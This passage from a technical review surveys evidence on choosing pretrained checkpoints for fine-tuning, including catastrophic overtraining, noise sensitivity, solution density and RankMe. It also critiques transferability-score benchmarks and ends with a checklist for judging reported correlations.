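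They place the start of the decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens. But they tested only one checkpoint between 1.9 and 3.1 trillion, at 2.4 trillion, so the best checkpoint could lie anywhere in that range.

With images, by contrast, the fine-tuned model's score on image questions kept rising up to the last checkpoint, while its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell. The last checkpoint was therefore the best choice only for someone who wanted answers about images and didn't need to preserve the model's common sense.

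### Growing sensitivity to weight changes

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise to the weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here γ sets the strength of the noise, and Σ scales it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before pretraining. The same amount of noise harmed a model more the longer it had trained. Early in pretraining, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy version improved too. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and the noisy version got worse. With stronger noise, this decline began earlier in pretraining.

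Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At a fixed learning rate, it moved the weights about the same distance however long the model had been pretrained, but it reduced the model's performance on ordinary web text more after longer pretraining.

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each checkpoint, and a more sensitive model may do well with a lower one. The table shows results for the 30-million-parameter model at the learning rate that worked best on each target task. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

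| Fine-tuning task | Does long pretraining eventually worsen perplexity on the task? | On web text? |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | No | Yes |
| Python code | No | Yes |
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | No | No |
| Film reviews (MR) | No | Yes |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | Yes | Yes |
| Types of question (TREC) | Yes | No |

Longer pretraining eventually harmed performance on the target task in two of six cases, and the model's general ability in four. Catastrophic overtraining therefore more often makes a model forget general abilities than fail to learn the new task.

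A simple model by Springer and colleagues shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network learns a set of features one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning a feature of size σₙ lowers the pretraining loss by σₙ², but it also gives the noise another direction in which to do damage. With d inputs and noise of variance γ², the expected loss of the noisy network changes by about

(2dγ² − σₙ) σₙ

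If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of size 3 lowers the loss by 7.5, and learning one of size 1 lowers it by 0.5. Learning a feature of size 0.4 raises the loss by 0.04, so pretraining should have stopped before the model learned that feature.

In the fine-tuning version, training moves each learned feature from σₙ to the value τₙ that suits the target. This adds (τₙ − σₙ)² to the pretraining loss. If τₙ is more than twice σₙ, the increase is larger than the σₙ² saved by learning the feature. Features the network did not learn in pretraining stay at zero. Longer pretraining therefore never harms the target task in this model, because it gives fine-tuning more features to adjust. The theory explains the forgetting, but not the lower AlpacaEval scores or the results on RTE and TREC.

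The trace of the Hessian measures how flat the loss is around a checkpoint, meaning how little it rises when very small amounts of noise are added to the weights. Springer and colleagues found that larger changes, whether from random noise or fine-tuning, raised the loss well above what the Hessian predicts. Fine-tuning can therefore do more damage than we would expect from a checkpoint's flatness.

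### When later checkpoints are still better

Model size matters. Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,400 for OLMo-1B at its best checkpoint. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger model would start to decline at about 17 trillion tokens, but no experiment in the paper goes that far.

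The effect of longer pretraining also depends on how the best learning rate for fine-tuning changes. If it stays the same, both performance on the target task and general ability should eventually suffer. If it falls slowly, the target task may keep improving while general ability declines. If it falls quickly, both can keep improving, because fine-tuning needs only small changes to the weights. A developer can choose a smaller learning rate or penalise large changes to the weights, but this may leave the model worse at the new task.

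The linear theory also implies that later checkpoints should remain better when the target resembles the pretraining data, since fine-tuning then has little to change. In the earlier paper *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, models kept improving after their loss had converged. This doesn't contradict the new results because, as Springer and colleagues point out, pretraining on web text rarely converges.

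A more serious complication in the OLMo-1B results is that all six checkpoints came from one run, in which the learning rate fell as training went on. The checkpoint at 3.1 trillion tokens had therefore trained for longer and reached a lower learning rate than the one at 2.4 trillion. The small models avoid this problem because each had its own complete schedule, ending at a learning rate of zero. But they are evidence about how long to pretrain, not about which checkpoint to take from a single run.

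*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reduced forgetting by using an optimizer that seeks out flat regions of the loss. It lists large learning rates among the choices that have a similar effect, so the falling learning rate could explain part of the decline in OLMo-1B. The falling rate could also have limited the decline, since *EvoLM* found that checkpoints from the middle of a run did worse than models trained for the same length with a complete schedule.

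In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found that the last checkpoint was best for the data used in fine-tuning but not for different data. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on Anthropic-HH, using a set-up that Springer helped to build. With longer pretraining, the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH examples kept falling, but the loss on another set of instructions stopped improving or rose.

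### Choosing a checkpoint with a small test suite

In the September 2026 study *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues found that models change in a much less orderly way than a general rule such as "stop at 2.5 trillion tokens" assumes. Such a rule relies on a model getting better and then worse. They wrote six kinds of test in which copying an obvious pattern gives the wrong answer. One gives a series of additions and subtractions whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question whose answer breaks the sequence. Others reverse the labels on film reviews, use true statements that sound false, or pose puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

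On this arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining. One further training step barely changed the results, so the last few steps did not cause the swings. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

Wen and colleagues used the suite to pick two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens with consistently high scores and one at 4.9 trillion with consistently low scores. They gave both the same further training in mathematics, then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one scored 29.8%. After a separate round of general training that included a few safety examples, the earlier checkpoint's safe behaviour was also considerably harder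 to undermine.

The comparison with 4.9 trillion tokens makes the benefit look larger than it would be in practice, because the suite had identified that checkpoint as a poor one. A fairer comparison is with the checkpoints that a developer would choose by default. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion still did better on GPQA and on safety than the final pretraining checkpoint. It also beat the final checkpoint from mid-training, a later stage that usually uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Several other checkpoints that the researchers sampled nearby did worse too.

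The later checkpoints did better on mathematics, the subject of the fine-tuning, so continuing pretraining to the end would have been right if the aim had been to solve mathematics problems. The suite helped to find a checkpoint whose new skills carried over to other subjects.

The suite contains questions with known answers, so it uses labels, but none come from the target task. Anyone can therefore run it before choosing a target task. It also takes little computation, since the model only assigns probabilities to short answers, with no further training.

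It is hard to know which tests to include, because scores on different tests often rose and fell at different times. The correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 even between two sets of film reviews, and it was close to zero between sentiment and topic classification. Another suite might therefore have picked a different checkpoint. Wen and colleagues chose checkpoints with consistently high or low results and did not report how well the suite ranks all the checkpoints in a run. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance could account for part of the 6.5-point difference.

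Some further evidence suggests that the swings affect fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on computer code with security flaws, then asked them unrelated questions. The same training made some checkpoints behave worse and others slightly better. Ordinary benchmark scores would have been poor predictors of these differences.

### Solution density

Other researchers have looked for signs of adaptability in the weights themselves. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measure how often a random change to the weights improves a model's score on a task. They call this share the solution density:

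δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the score, ε is random noise, and m is the smallest improvement that counts. If 80 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least five points higher than the original, δ(5 points) is 0.08. δ is similar to Munn and Wei's free energy, which also depends on how many nearby weights work well but uses the pretraining loss instead of a task score.

Gan and Isola found that solution density rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In large models, it was high enough that one could improve a model by trying random changes to its weights. Their method, RandOpt, makes thousands of copies of a model with random noise added to the weights, keeps the best 50 or so, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. It performed about as well as standard reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of training computation.

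This is compatible with the finding that noise damages overtrained models, because Gan and Isola measured individual tasks, while Springer and colleagues measured the loss on web text. A random change can make a model better at arithmetic and worse at most other things. The improved copies were specialists, and those of larger models were more specialised. A high density on one task is therefore weak evidence of a high density on another.

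Solution density can't replace target labels, because computing it for a task requires a score on that task. Gan and Isola used it to compare models of different sizes and to explain why random search works. They did not test whether it can rank checkpoints from the same training run by their accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

Ranking checkpoints by density might be wrong because density measures improvement over each checkpoint's own score, so it can favour a worse starting point. Suppose checkpoint A scores 40%, and 30% of random changes improve it by five points. Checkpoint B scores 70%, but only 10% of changes improve it that much. A has the higher density, but B is already far ahead. In Gan and Isola's small experiments with curves, a network pretrained on exactly the right type of curve was the best choice for the task but had almost no room to improve.

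The other reason is that an improvement may be superficial. On school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points through correcting its reasoning and by 19.0 points through putting answers in the format the marking program expected. A checkpoint that formats its answers poorly could therefore have a high solution density without being especially good at learning mathematics.

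### The margin-to-spread ratio

The margin-to-spread ratio needs only held-out pretraining text. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, introduced it while comparing two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, known as a logit. For each token that the model predicts correctly, the ratio is

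(correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of the wrong logits

A high ratio means that the correct token's logit is far above the average of the wrong ones, relative to their spread. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 8 and the wrong ones have 2, 0 and −2, the ratio is 4.9. If the wrong ones have 5, 0 and −5, their average is still 0 but the ratio falls to 2.0. The highest wrong logit is now only 3 below the correct one instead of 6, so a smaller disturbance could change the model's prediction. A model's overall score is the median ratio over the tokens it predicts correctly.

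They computed this ratio for 72 models with 30 to 600 million parameters, then added noise to each model's weights until its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a higher ratio tolerated more noise (Spearman's rho = 0.83). Among models trained with the same optimizer, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.93.

The 0.83 correlation is with noise tolerance, not with accuracy after fine-tuning. The evidence on fine-tuning is less direct and comes from the paper's main experiment, which covered nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Li, Gai and colleagues compared models by how much they learned from the new data and how much they forgot. Models pretrained with Muon balanced the two better when there was little pretraining data, but those pretrained with AdamW did so when there was more, even though Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss. When the fine-tuning data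 was a collection of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 for models with 600 million.

Choosing by source validation would have meant picking Muon every time, which was wrong once there was enough data. The margin-to-spread ratio switched in the right direction, from favouring Muon with little data to favouring AdamW with a lot. But the ratio may switch at a different amount of data than the fine-tuning results do, and this comparison of two optimizers doesn't show that it can rank checkpoints from one run.

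The ratio and noise tolerance can also rank models differently. In the noise experiments, AdamW models lost less than Muon models at every amount of data tested, yet the ratio was higher for Muon when data was limited. This may be why the correlation was higher within each optimizer than across both, and is a reason not to use the ratio to compare checkpoints from different training recipes.

A simpler measure is the pretraining loss after adding noise to the weights, which combines how good a checkpoint is with how easily changes damage it. By this measure, Muon did better than AdamW with little data but worse with more. When the noise was strong, AdamW overtook Muon sooner in larger models, as it did after fine-tuning. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, this loss fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, so it could in principle indicate when to stop. But the result depends on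 the strength of the noise, and a developer would have to guess which strength corresponds to the planned fine-tuning.

### RankMe during language-model training

Random noise shows how fragile a model is, while RankMe measures how many directions its features use. Self-supervised image networks with higher RankMe generally had more accurate linear probes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked RankMe through the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using the features of the last token in passages of web text. They calculated it from shares of variance instead of the shares of singular values used in the original formula.

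The loss fell almost continuously, but RankMe went through three phases:

| Phase | RankMe | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly | Little beyond repetitive text |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Short phrases that are common in the training data |
| Compression | Falls again | Connections across longer passages |

The same sequence appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although the largest amounts of training sometimes brought further rises and falls. In a simplified network, Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the sequence only when some tokens were much more common than others and the network had fewer features than tokens. Both conditions hold for ordinary language models.

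Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe would usually have been a mistake. Pythia models improved on science questions during both expansion and compression, but most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during compression, when RankMe was falling. At the RankMe peak, they had yet to learn much of what they would eventually know. The models were tested without fine-tuning, but a checkpoint that lacks this knowledge is unlikely to be a good general starting point.

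Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest RankMe would not work either, because RankMe is also low after warm-up, when the model has learned almost nothing. Using only the leading directions, as the label-free version of DISCO does, is also not enough. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in OLMo-2-7B's features reduced its accuracy on science questions from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing those ten instead left accuracy at 96.6%.

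The fine-tuning results for OLMo-2-1B don't settle whether its last checkpoint is the best one to use. As pretraining continued, RankMe rose and the fine-tuned models did better on Anthropic-HH, but their results on other instructions stopped improving or got worse. A higher RankMe therefore didn't consistently go with better results after fine-tuning.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned each checkpoint twice, once on Anthropic-HH and once on Alpaca Farm, and had a judge compare the two versions. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of comparisons for less-trained checkpoints but only 9% for more-trained ones. They take this as a sign that overtrained models are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Both models in each comparison came from the same checkpoint, so the drop isn't evidence that later checkpoints were worse, and the Alpaca Farm version may have improved more.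 The researchers leave testing RankMe as a way to choose checkpoints to future work.

Wen and colleagues tested how well RankMe and several related measures correlated with scores on their own suite. For each measure, they picked the network layer with the strongest correlation. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but doing the same with random numbers gave about 0.4. A measure could also have a strong positive correlation in one layer and a strong negative one in another, so a user without labels wouldn't know which layer to trust. They tested the checkpoints without fine-tuning them, so the results aren't direct evidence about accuracy after fine-tuning.

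### Differences that appear only in later training

After pretraining a language model, many developers first fine-tune it on example answers, then train it further with reinforcement learning or comparisons between good and bad answers. The checkpoint that performs best after the first stage may not perform best after the last.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a partly pretrained model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the tokens that came before. After the same fine-tuning on example answers, all six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. But when all six then received the same further training, the results were very different, both with preference data and with reinforcement learning. Test scores after the first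 fine-tuning, even with labels for every test, would have given little reason to choose one version over another.

Test scores after the first stage can also be a misleading guide to the final result. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1 and 5.8 epochs before reinforcement learning. Longer fine-tuning reduced the variety of the model's answers, so reinforcement learning had fewer differences between good and bad attempts to learn from. The best score after reinforcement learning, the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts, fell from 0.806 for the shortest fine-tuning to 0.481 for the longest. Models that were more accurate before reinforcement learning tended to end up worse after it.

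## How far can the reported correlations be trusted?

Most of the evidence on these criteria comes from experiments in which researchers collect candidates and labelled target tasks, fine-tune every candidate on every task, and check whether a criterion's scores predict the resulting accuracies. The correlation depends on the criterion, but also on the researchers' choice of candidates, tasks and fine-tuning method. Several recent studies suggest that these choices explain a good part of the published results.

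### How researchers test a criterion

Later evaluations borrow much of their design from NeuCRaB, the neural checkpoint ranking benchmark that Li, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its main candidates are 16 networks with the same architecture but different pretraining, 12 checkpoints saved during three pretraining runs, and 13 networks with different architectures. The four target datasets cover everyday objects, flowers, scenes and tissue scans. The team fully fine-tuned each candidate on each target with all 48 combinations of eight learning rates and six training lengths, and kept the best test accuracy. Using a single setting would have favoured the candidates it suited.

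They compared the scores with these accuracies using correlations and measures of how good the chosen candidate was. One such measure, relative accuracy, divides the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate by the best accuracy available. The table shows some results for the 13 architectures, averaged over the four tasks. All four methods use target labels.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Relative accuracy of first choice |
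|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.51 | 99.66% |
| LEEP | 0.45 | 97.36% |
| Linear probe, fully trained | 0.37 | 99.66% |
| Fine-tuning for one epoch | 0.12 | 98.28% |

LEEP ranked the whole group better than the linear probe did, but its top-ranked checkpoint was worse than the probe's. One epoch of fine-tuning gave an almost useless ranking overall, but its top-ranked checkpoint was still better than LEEP's.

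The group of 12 checkpoints comes closest to the problem of choosing from a training run. It has four checkpoints from each of three runs, one on ImageNet, one on photographs of plants and animals, and one on scenes. The linear probe had a tau of 0.69 on this group and N-LEEP had 0.67. But 48 of the 66 pairs compare checkpoints from different runs. Going by Li, Jia and colleagues' published accuracies, ranking the three runs correctly for each task and ordering the checkpoints within each run at random would give an average tau of about 0.54. Ranking the runs correctly and always preferring the later checkpoint within each run would give 0.69, the same as the linear probe. Ranking the runs this way requires labels, but a tau near 0.7 on this group is still weak evidence that a method can choose within a run.

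### Task-agnostic and task-aware search

Renggli and colleagues focused on regret rather than correlation. They fine-tuned 46 models on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, using two learning rates and five repetitions, for a total of 8,740 fine-tuned models. For each model and task, they took the median of the five results.

They compared task-agnostic search, such as taking the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy, with task-aware search, which uses the target dataset. Their task-aware search trained a linear or nearest-neighbour classifier on each model's features, so it needed labels. Many label-free criteria lie in between, because they use the target's inputs but not its labels.

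Whether task-agnostic or task-aware search worked better depended on the pool. Among 16 specialists with the same architecture, the linear probe did better on almost every dataset. On the full pool of 46, each kind of search did better about equally often. When the candidates were different architectures all trained on ImageNet, the linear probe did poorly. Renggli and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, which fine-tunes the best task-agnostic choice and the best task-aware ones, then keeps the most accurate. When two models were fine-tuned, the hybrid did much better on the full pool than taking the linear probe's top two.

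The same idea could work with a label-free criterion instead of the linear probe, if there will be enough labels later to compare the two fine-tuned models. It would limit the damage when the criterion fails, though none of these studies tested it.

### A benchmark that a fixed ranking can solve

By 2025, many papers on transferability scores for images used nearly the same test, which Singh and colleagues call the standard benchmark. Its 11 candidate models are four ResNets, three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, and two small networks designed for devices such as phones. Researchers fine-tune each model with 20 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, then compute a weighted Kendall's tau.

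Seven of the 11 candidates are larger and smaller versions of two designs. Larger versions are usually more accurate, so a score can correlate well with accuracy just by increasing with model size. ResNet-152 came first on eight of the ten datasets that Singh and colleagues examined, and second place always went to one of the same three networks. The two small networks were consistently near the bottom.

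Singh and colleagues used one fixed ranking of the networks for every dataset to show how easy it is to do well on the test. The ranking alternates ResNets and DenseNets from largest to smallest and puts the other four networks last. The table compares it with three label-based scores.

| Dataset | Fixed order | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
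| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The comparison probably makes the fixed order look better than it is. The order ranks GoogLeNet above the much larger Inception v3, so it isn't based on size alone, and Singh and colleagues may have chosen it with the accuracies in mind. Even so, a fixed order can reach 0.91 only if the true ranking barely changes from task to task, and a benchmark like that can't test whether a score finds the right model for a particular task.

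Without the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every score's correlation fell below 0.6 on all datasets except textures and pets. Only seven candidates remained, so chance also affects those figures more.

These experiments used label-based scores, but the problem comes from the pool of checkpoints, so it affects label-free scores too. On a pool of this kind, ETran's energy score reached a correlation of 0.48, and a score based on variation within source classes reached 0.725. Both are well below 0.91, although the target datasets differ.

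Singh and colleagues recommend at most one network per family, similar sizes, and a mixture of architectures such as convolutional networks and transformers. The datasets should be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and different models should perform best on different tasks. If one model is always best, they suggest asking whether a transferability score is needed for the task at all.

They also want researchers to recompute the correlation with some candidates left out, and to report whether large differences in score go with large differences in accuracy. On the pets dataset, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 points or 2.5, so a user can't tell from it whether the higher-scoring model is worth the extra computation.

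The language experiments in the LogME paper have the same problem. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six tasks. LogME had a perfect correlation on three of them, but those three had only four candidates each, and a random ordering of four candidates is perfect one time in 24.

### Changing the sources, the sample and the measure

Published comparisons of label-based scores often contradict one another. NCE beat LEEP in the paper that introduced LogME, but LEEP beat NCE in two others. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) investigated why with 715,000 experiments that differed in candidates, target or evaluation measure. Small changes could alter which score won. GBC, which measures how much the target classes overlap in feature space, consistently beat the H-score when the target was a particular street-scene dataset, whichever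 candidates were in the pool, but consistently lost to it on another target dataset. LogME was the best overall for choosing source datasets for segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), and N-LEEP was the best overall for choosing architectures for classification.

Rankings from seven label-based scores changed with the choice of images, even within one dataset, in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026). The study drew samples of 5% to 75% from each of eight medical datasets, keeping the class proportions the same and using five random seeds. Overall, the scores' rankings agreed poorly with the true rankings.

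Claßen and colleagues also fine-tuned the candidates twice, choosing the training settings once for accuracy and once for AUROC, and got different true rankings. AUROC measures how well a model separates classes and is less sensitive to unequal class sizes. The problem applies equally to label-free criteria, because the same score can look better or worse depending on which ranking it is compared with.

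Kazemi and colleagues varied the pretraining data. They trained the 11 architectures of the standard benchmark on four smaller datasets as well as ImageNet, and fully fine-tuned them on up to 11 targets. They also proposed a label-free score, which works as follows:

1. Run the target inputs through the candidate, with its original head, and take its top class for each input as a pseudo-label.
2. Fine-tune the candidate on these pseudo-labels for two epochs.
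3. Compute the earth mover's distance between the distribution of its weights before and after. A smaller distance is supposed to mean better transfer.

The table gives the average weighted tau that they report for each source.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance (label-free) | 0.458 | 0.327 | 0.251 | 0.358 | 0.283 |
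| ETran | 0.562 | 0.143 | 0.245 | 0.425 | 0.326 |
| SFDA | 0.501 | 0.292 | 0.211 | 0.322 | 0.514 |
| LogME | 0.534 | 0.261 | 0.214 | 0.385 | 0.395 |

ETran and LogME did best on networks pretrained on ImageNet, which researchers usually use to test them. The label-free score comes first for two of the five sources, but one of these wins appears to result from an arithmetic error. The ten results that Kazemi and colleagues print for SFDA with Caltech-101 average 0.323, not the reported 0.211, which would put SFDA ahead.

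The weight distance may also favour networks that are already very confident in their own answers, because they change little when trained to repeat them. It compares the overall distribution of weights, so two weights could swap values without changing the score. Still, on candidates with unusual pretraining data, a score that needs no target labels performed nearly as well as three that need them.

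In the same experiments, the ranking of the four scores depended heavily on the form of fine-tuning. On ImageNet networks, ETran was the best for full fine-tuning but the worst when only a new head was trained (0.431), while the weight distance went from worst to best (0.523). Averaged over all five sources, the weight distance led SFDA by 0.387 to 0.374 with head-only training, which Kazemi and colleagues describe as a 3.5% improvement.

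### Good correlations and poor choices

Three-dimensional medical scans are expensive to label and models for them are expensive to train, so a reliable shortlist would be valuable. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 23 candidates on 14 tasks, nine of them segmentation. No candidate was in the top three on every task, so this benchmark avoids the main fault of the standard one.

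They compared selection methods in detail on four segmentation tasks. The regret below is for a three-model shortlist and is measured in Dice points, which score the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100.

| Method | Needs target labels? | Kendall's tau | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRank | Yes | 0.433 | 0.160 |
| GBC | Yes | −0.188 | 1.121 |
| Fixed order from other tasks | No | 0.490 | 1.126 |
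| CC-FV | Yes | 0.447 | 1.253 |
| LogME | Yes | −0.107 | 1.526 |
| Random shortlist | No | – | 1.753 |

CC-FV, a score designed for segmentation, had a respectable correlation of 0.447, but the regret of its shortlists was only half a point lower than that of random ones. GBC ranked the candidates worse than chance, yet its shortlists were slightly better than CC-FV's. The fixed order, which uses only results from other tasks, had the highest correlation and also had lower regret than CC-FV.

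InsightRank, Tang and colleagues' own method, had a slightly lower correlation than CC-FV but about an eighth of the regret. It compares candidates in pairs, and the feature property it uses depends on whether the pair is two convolutional networks, two transformers or one of each. The result is promising but rests on four tasks, two of which have unresolved label problems.

On the five classification and regression tasks, InsightRank had the highest average tau of the methods compared (0.352), but none of its three-model shortlists contained the best model. Picking three of the 23 models at random for each task would miss the best one on all five tasks about half the time. Part of the correlation may come from telling the two main architectures apart, which improves the overall ranking but doesn't identify the best model. In matched comparisons across all 14 tasks, the convolutional design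 beat the transformer 57 times out of 70.

The study by Kwon and colleagues tests the same problem more directly, because all its methods are label-free. They choose among 43 vision-language models for zero-shot classification, using only text and results on earlier tasks. SWAB found more of the true top five models than earlier methods did, but its first choice was on average 7.39 points below the best model. The model with the highest ImageNet accuracy was 7.23 points below the best. Using the same model for all 22 targets would have left a gap of at least 5.52 points, even if that model had been chosen in hindsight.

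Across six methods, those that found more of the top five tended to make worse first choices, with a rank correlation of −0.83. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the six had nearly the same regret, between 7.11 and 7.39, and Kwon and colleagues had designed the other two to minimise regret. Their comparisons on individual targets are more informative. When two methods differed in how many of the top five they found, the one that found more had the higher regret 25.7% of the time, by an average of 3.32 points. When methods were compared by Kendall's tau for the top five instead, the one with the higher tau had the higher regret 43.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

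They also found that target results had leaked into the earlier tests. Researchers had chosen which features to use based on performance on all the datasets, including the one held out for testing. They had also used each model's ImageNet accuracy as an input while treating ImageNet as one of the targets. Removing both leaks lowered SWAB's tau for the top five from 0.320 to 0.283, and the tau of Zohar and colleagues' method from 0.267 to 0.180.

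Leaks of this kind are a particular risk for label-free criteria because many have settings to choose, such as which layer to measure or whether a high value is good. A researcher who chooses these settings by looking at target accuracies has used target labels, even if the formula contains none.

### Noise, related candidates and weak baselines

Problems with the candidate checkpoints or their measured accuracies affect tests of label-free criteria as well as label-based ones, because every criterion has to predict the same true ranking. But label-free criteria still need their own tests, since the poor results of particular label-based scores, such as LogME's 0.57 on the standard benchmark, don't show how well label-free criteria work.

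That ranking is often uncertain. On NeuCRaB's tissue scans, the 12 checkpoints from three runs all scored between 83.75% and 86.30%. On flowers, the ImageNet ResNet-50 saved at 300,000 steps beat the one saved at 270,000 by 2.24 points, but for a ResNet-101 trained the same way, the earlier checkpoint scored 0.90 points higher. Li, Jia and colleagues' tables give only the best result for each combination, so readers can't tell which of these differences would recur in a second fine-tuning run.

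Suppose the true accuracies of two checkpoints differ by 0.3 points, and random variation in fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Fine-tuning each checkpoint once would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. If the true accuracies of a whole set of checkpoints also have a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect score would have an expected Pearson correlation of only about

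0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

Averaging five runs per checkpoint would raise this to 0.91. Noise therefore makes both good and bad criteria harder to identify, most of all when comparing neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

Small pools add a further source of chance. If a score is useless and the n candidates are independent, Kendall's tau has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

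If a score is unrelated to fine-tuned performance, the standard deviation of Kendall's τ between them is 0.49 for four candidates, 0.23 for 11 and 0.15 for 23. With 11 candidates, a useless score will therefore have a τ above 0.46 or below −0.46 about one time in 20.

Real candidates are rarely independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than it would be if they were. Twelve checkpoints from three training runs may provide little more information than three checkpoints, at least about differences between runs. Adding target tasks helps less than it seems to if the same models perform best on all of them. In the comparison of 260 vision models, Arputharaj and colleagues resampled related networks in whole groups, but most studies treat every checkpoint as independent.

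Weak baselines make a criterion look better than it is. If using the same ranking for every target beats LogME by more than a label-free score does, then beating LogME is fairly weak evidence for that score. For a model zoo, the relevant baselines are ranking by model size, ImageNet accuracy or average results on earlier tasks. For checkpoints from one training run, they are taking the last checkpoint and selecting by source validation. A linear probe needs labels, but it is also worth including because it shows how much accuracy is lost without them.

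### A checklist for reading a claimed correlation

1. Which accuracy does the criterion predict? Results for a linear probe, a briefly trained head or zero-shot classification may not hold for full fine-tuning.
2. Do the candidates differ in the same way as those in the real choice? For a training run, look for a correlation within single runs, not one pooled over several.
3. How well would a fixed ranking do? If the same model wins almost every task, a high correlation doesn't show that the criterion responds to the task.
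4. How many independent candidates are there? Count families or pretraining runs, and check whether the result survives leaving one out.
5. Are the accuracy differences larger than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs?
6. What is the regret for the number of models one can afford to fine-tune, and how does it compare with a random shortlist and the usual default?
7. Did target labels influence any setting of a criterion described as label-free?
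8. How large is the regret on the worst task? Without labels, a user can't tell in advance whether the new task will be like that one.
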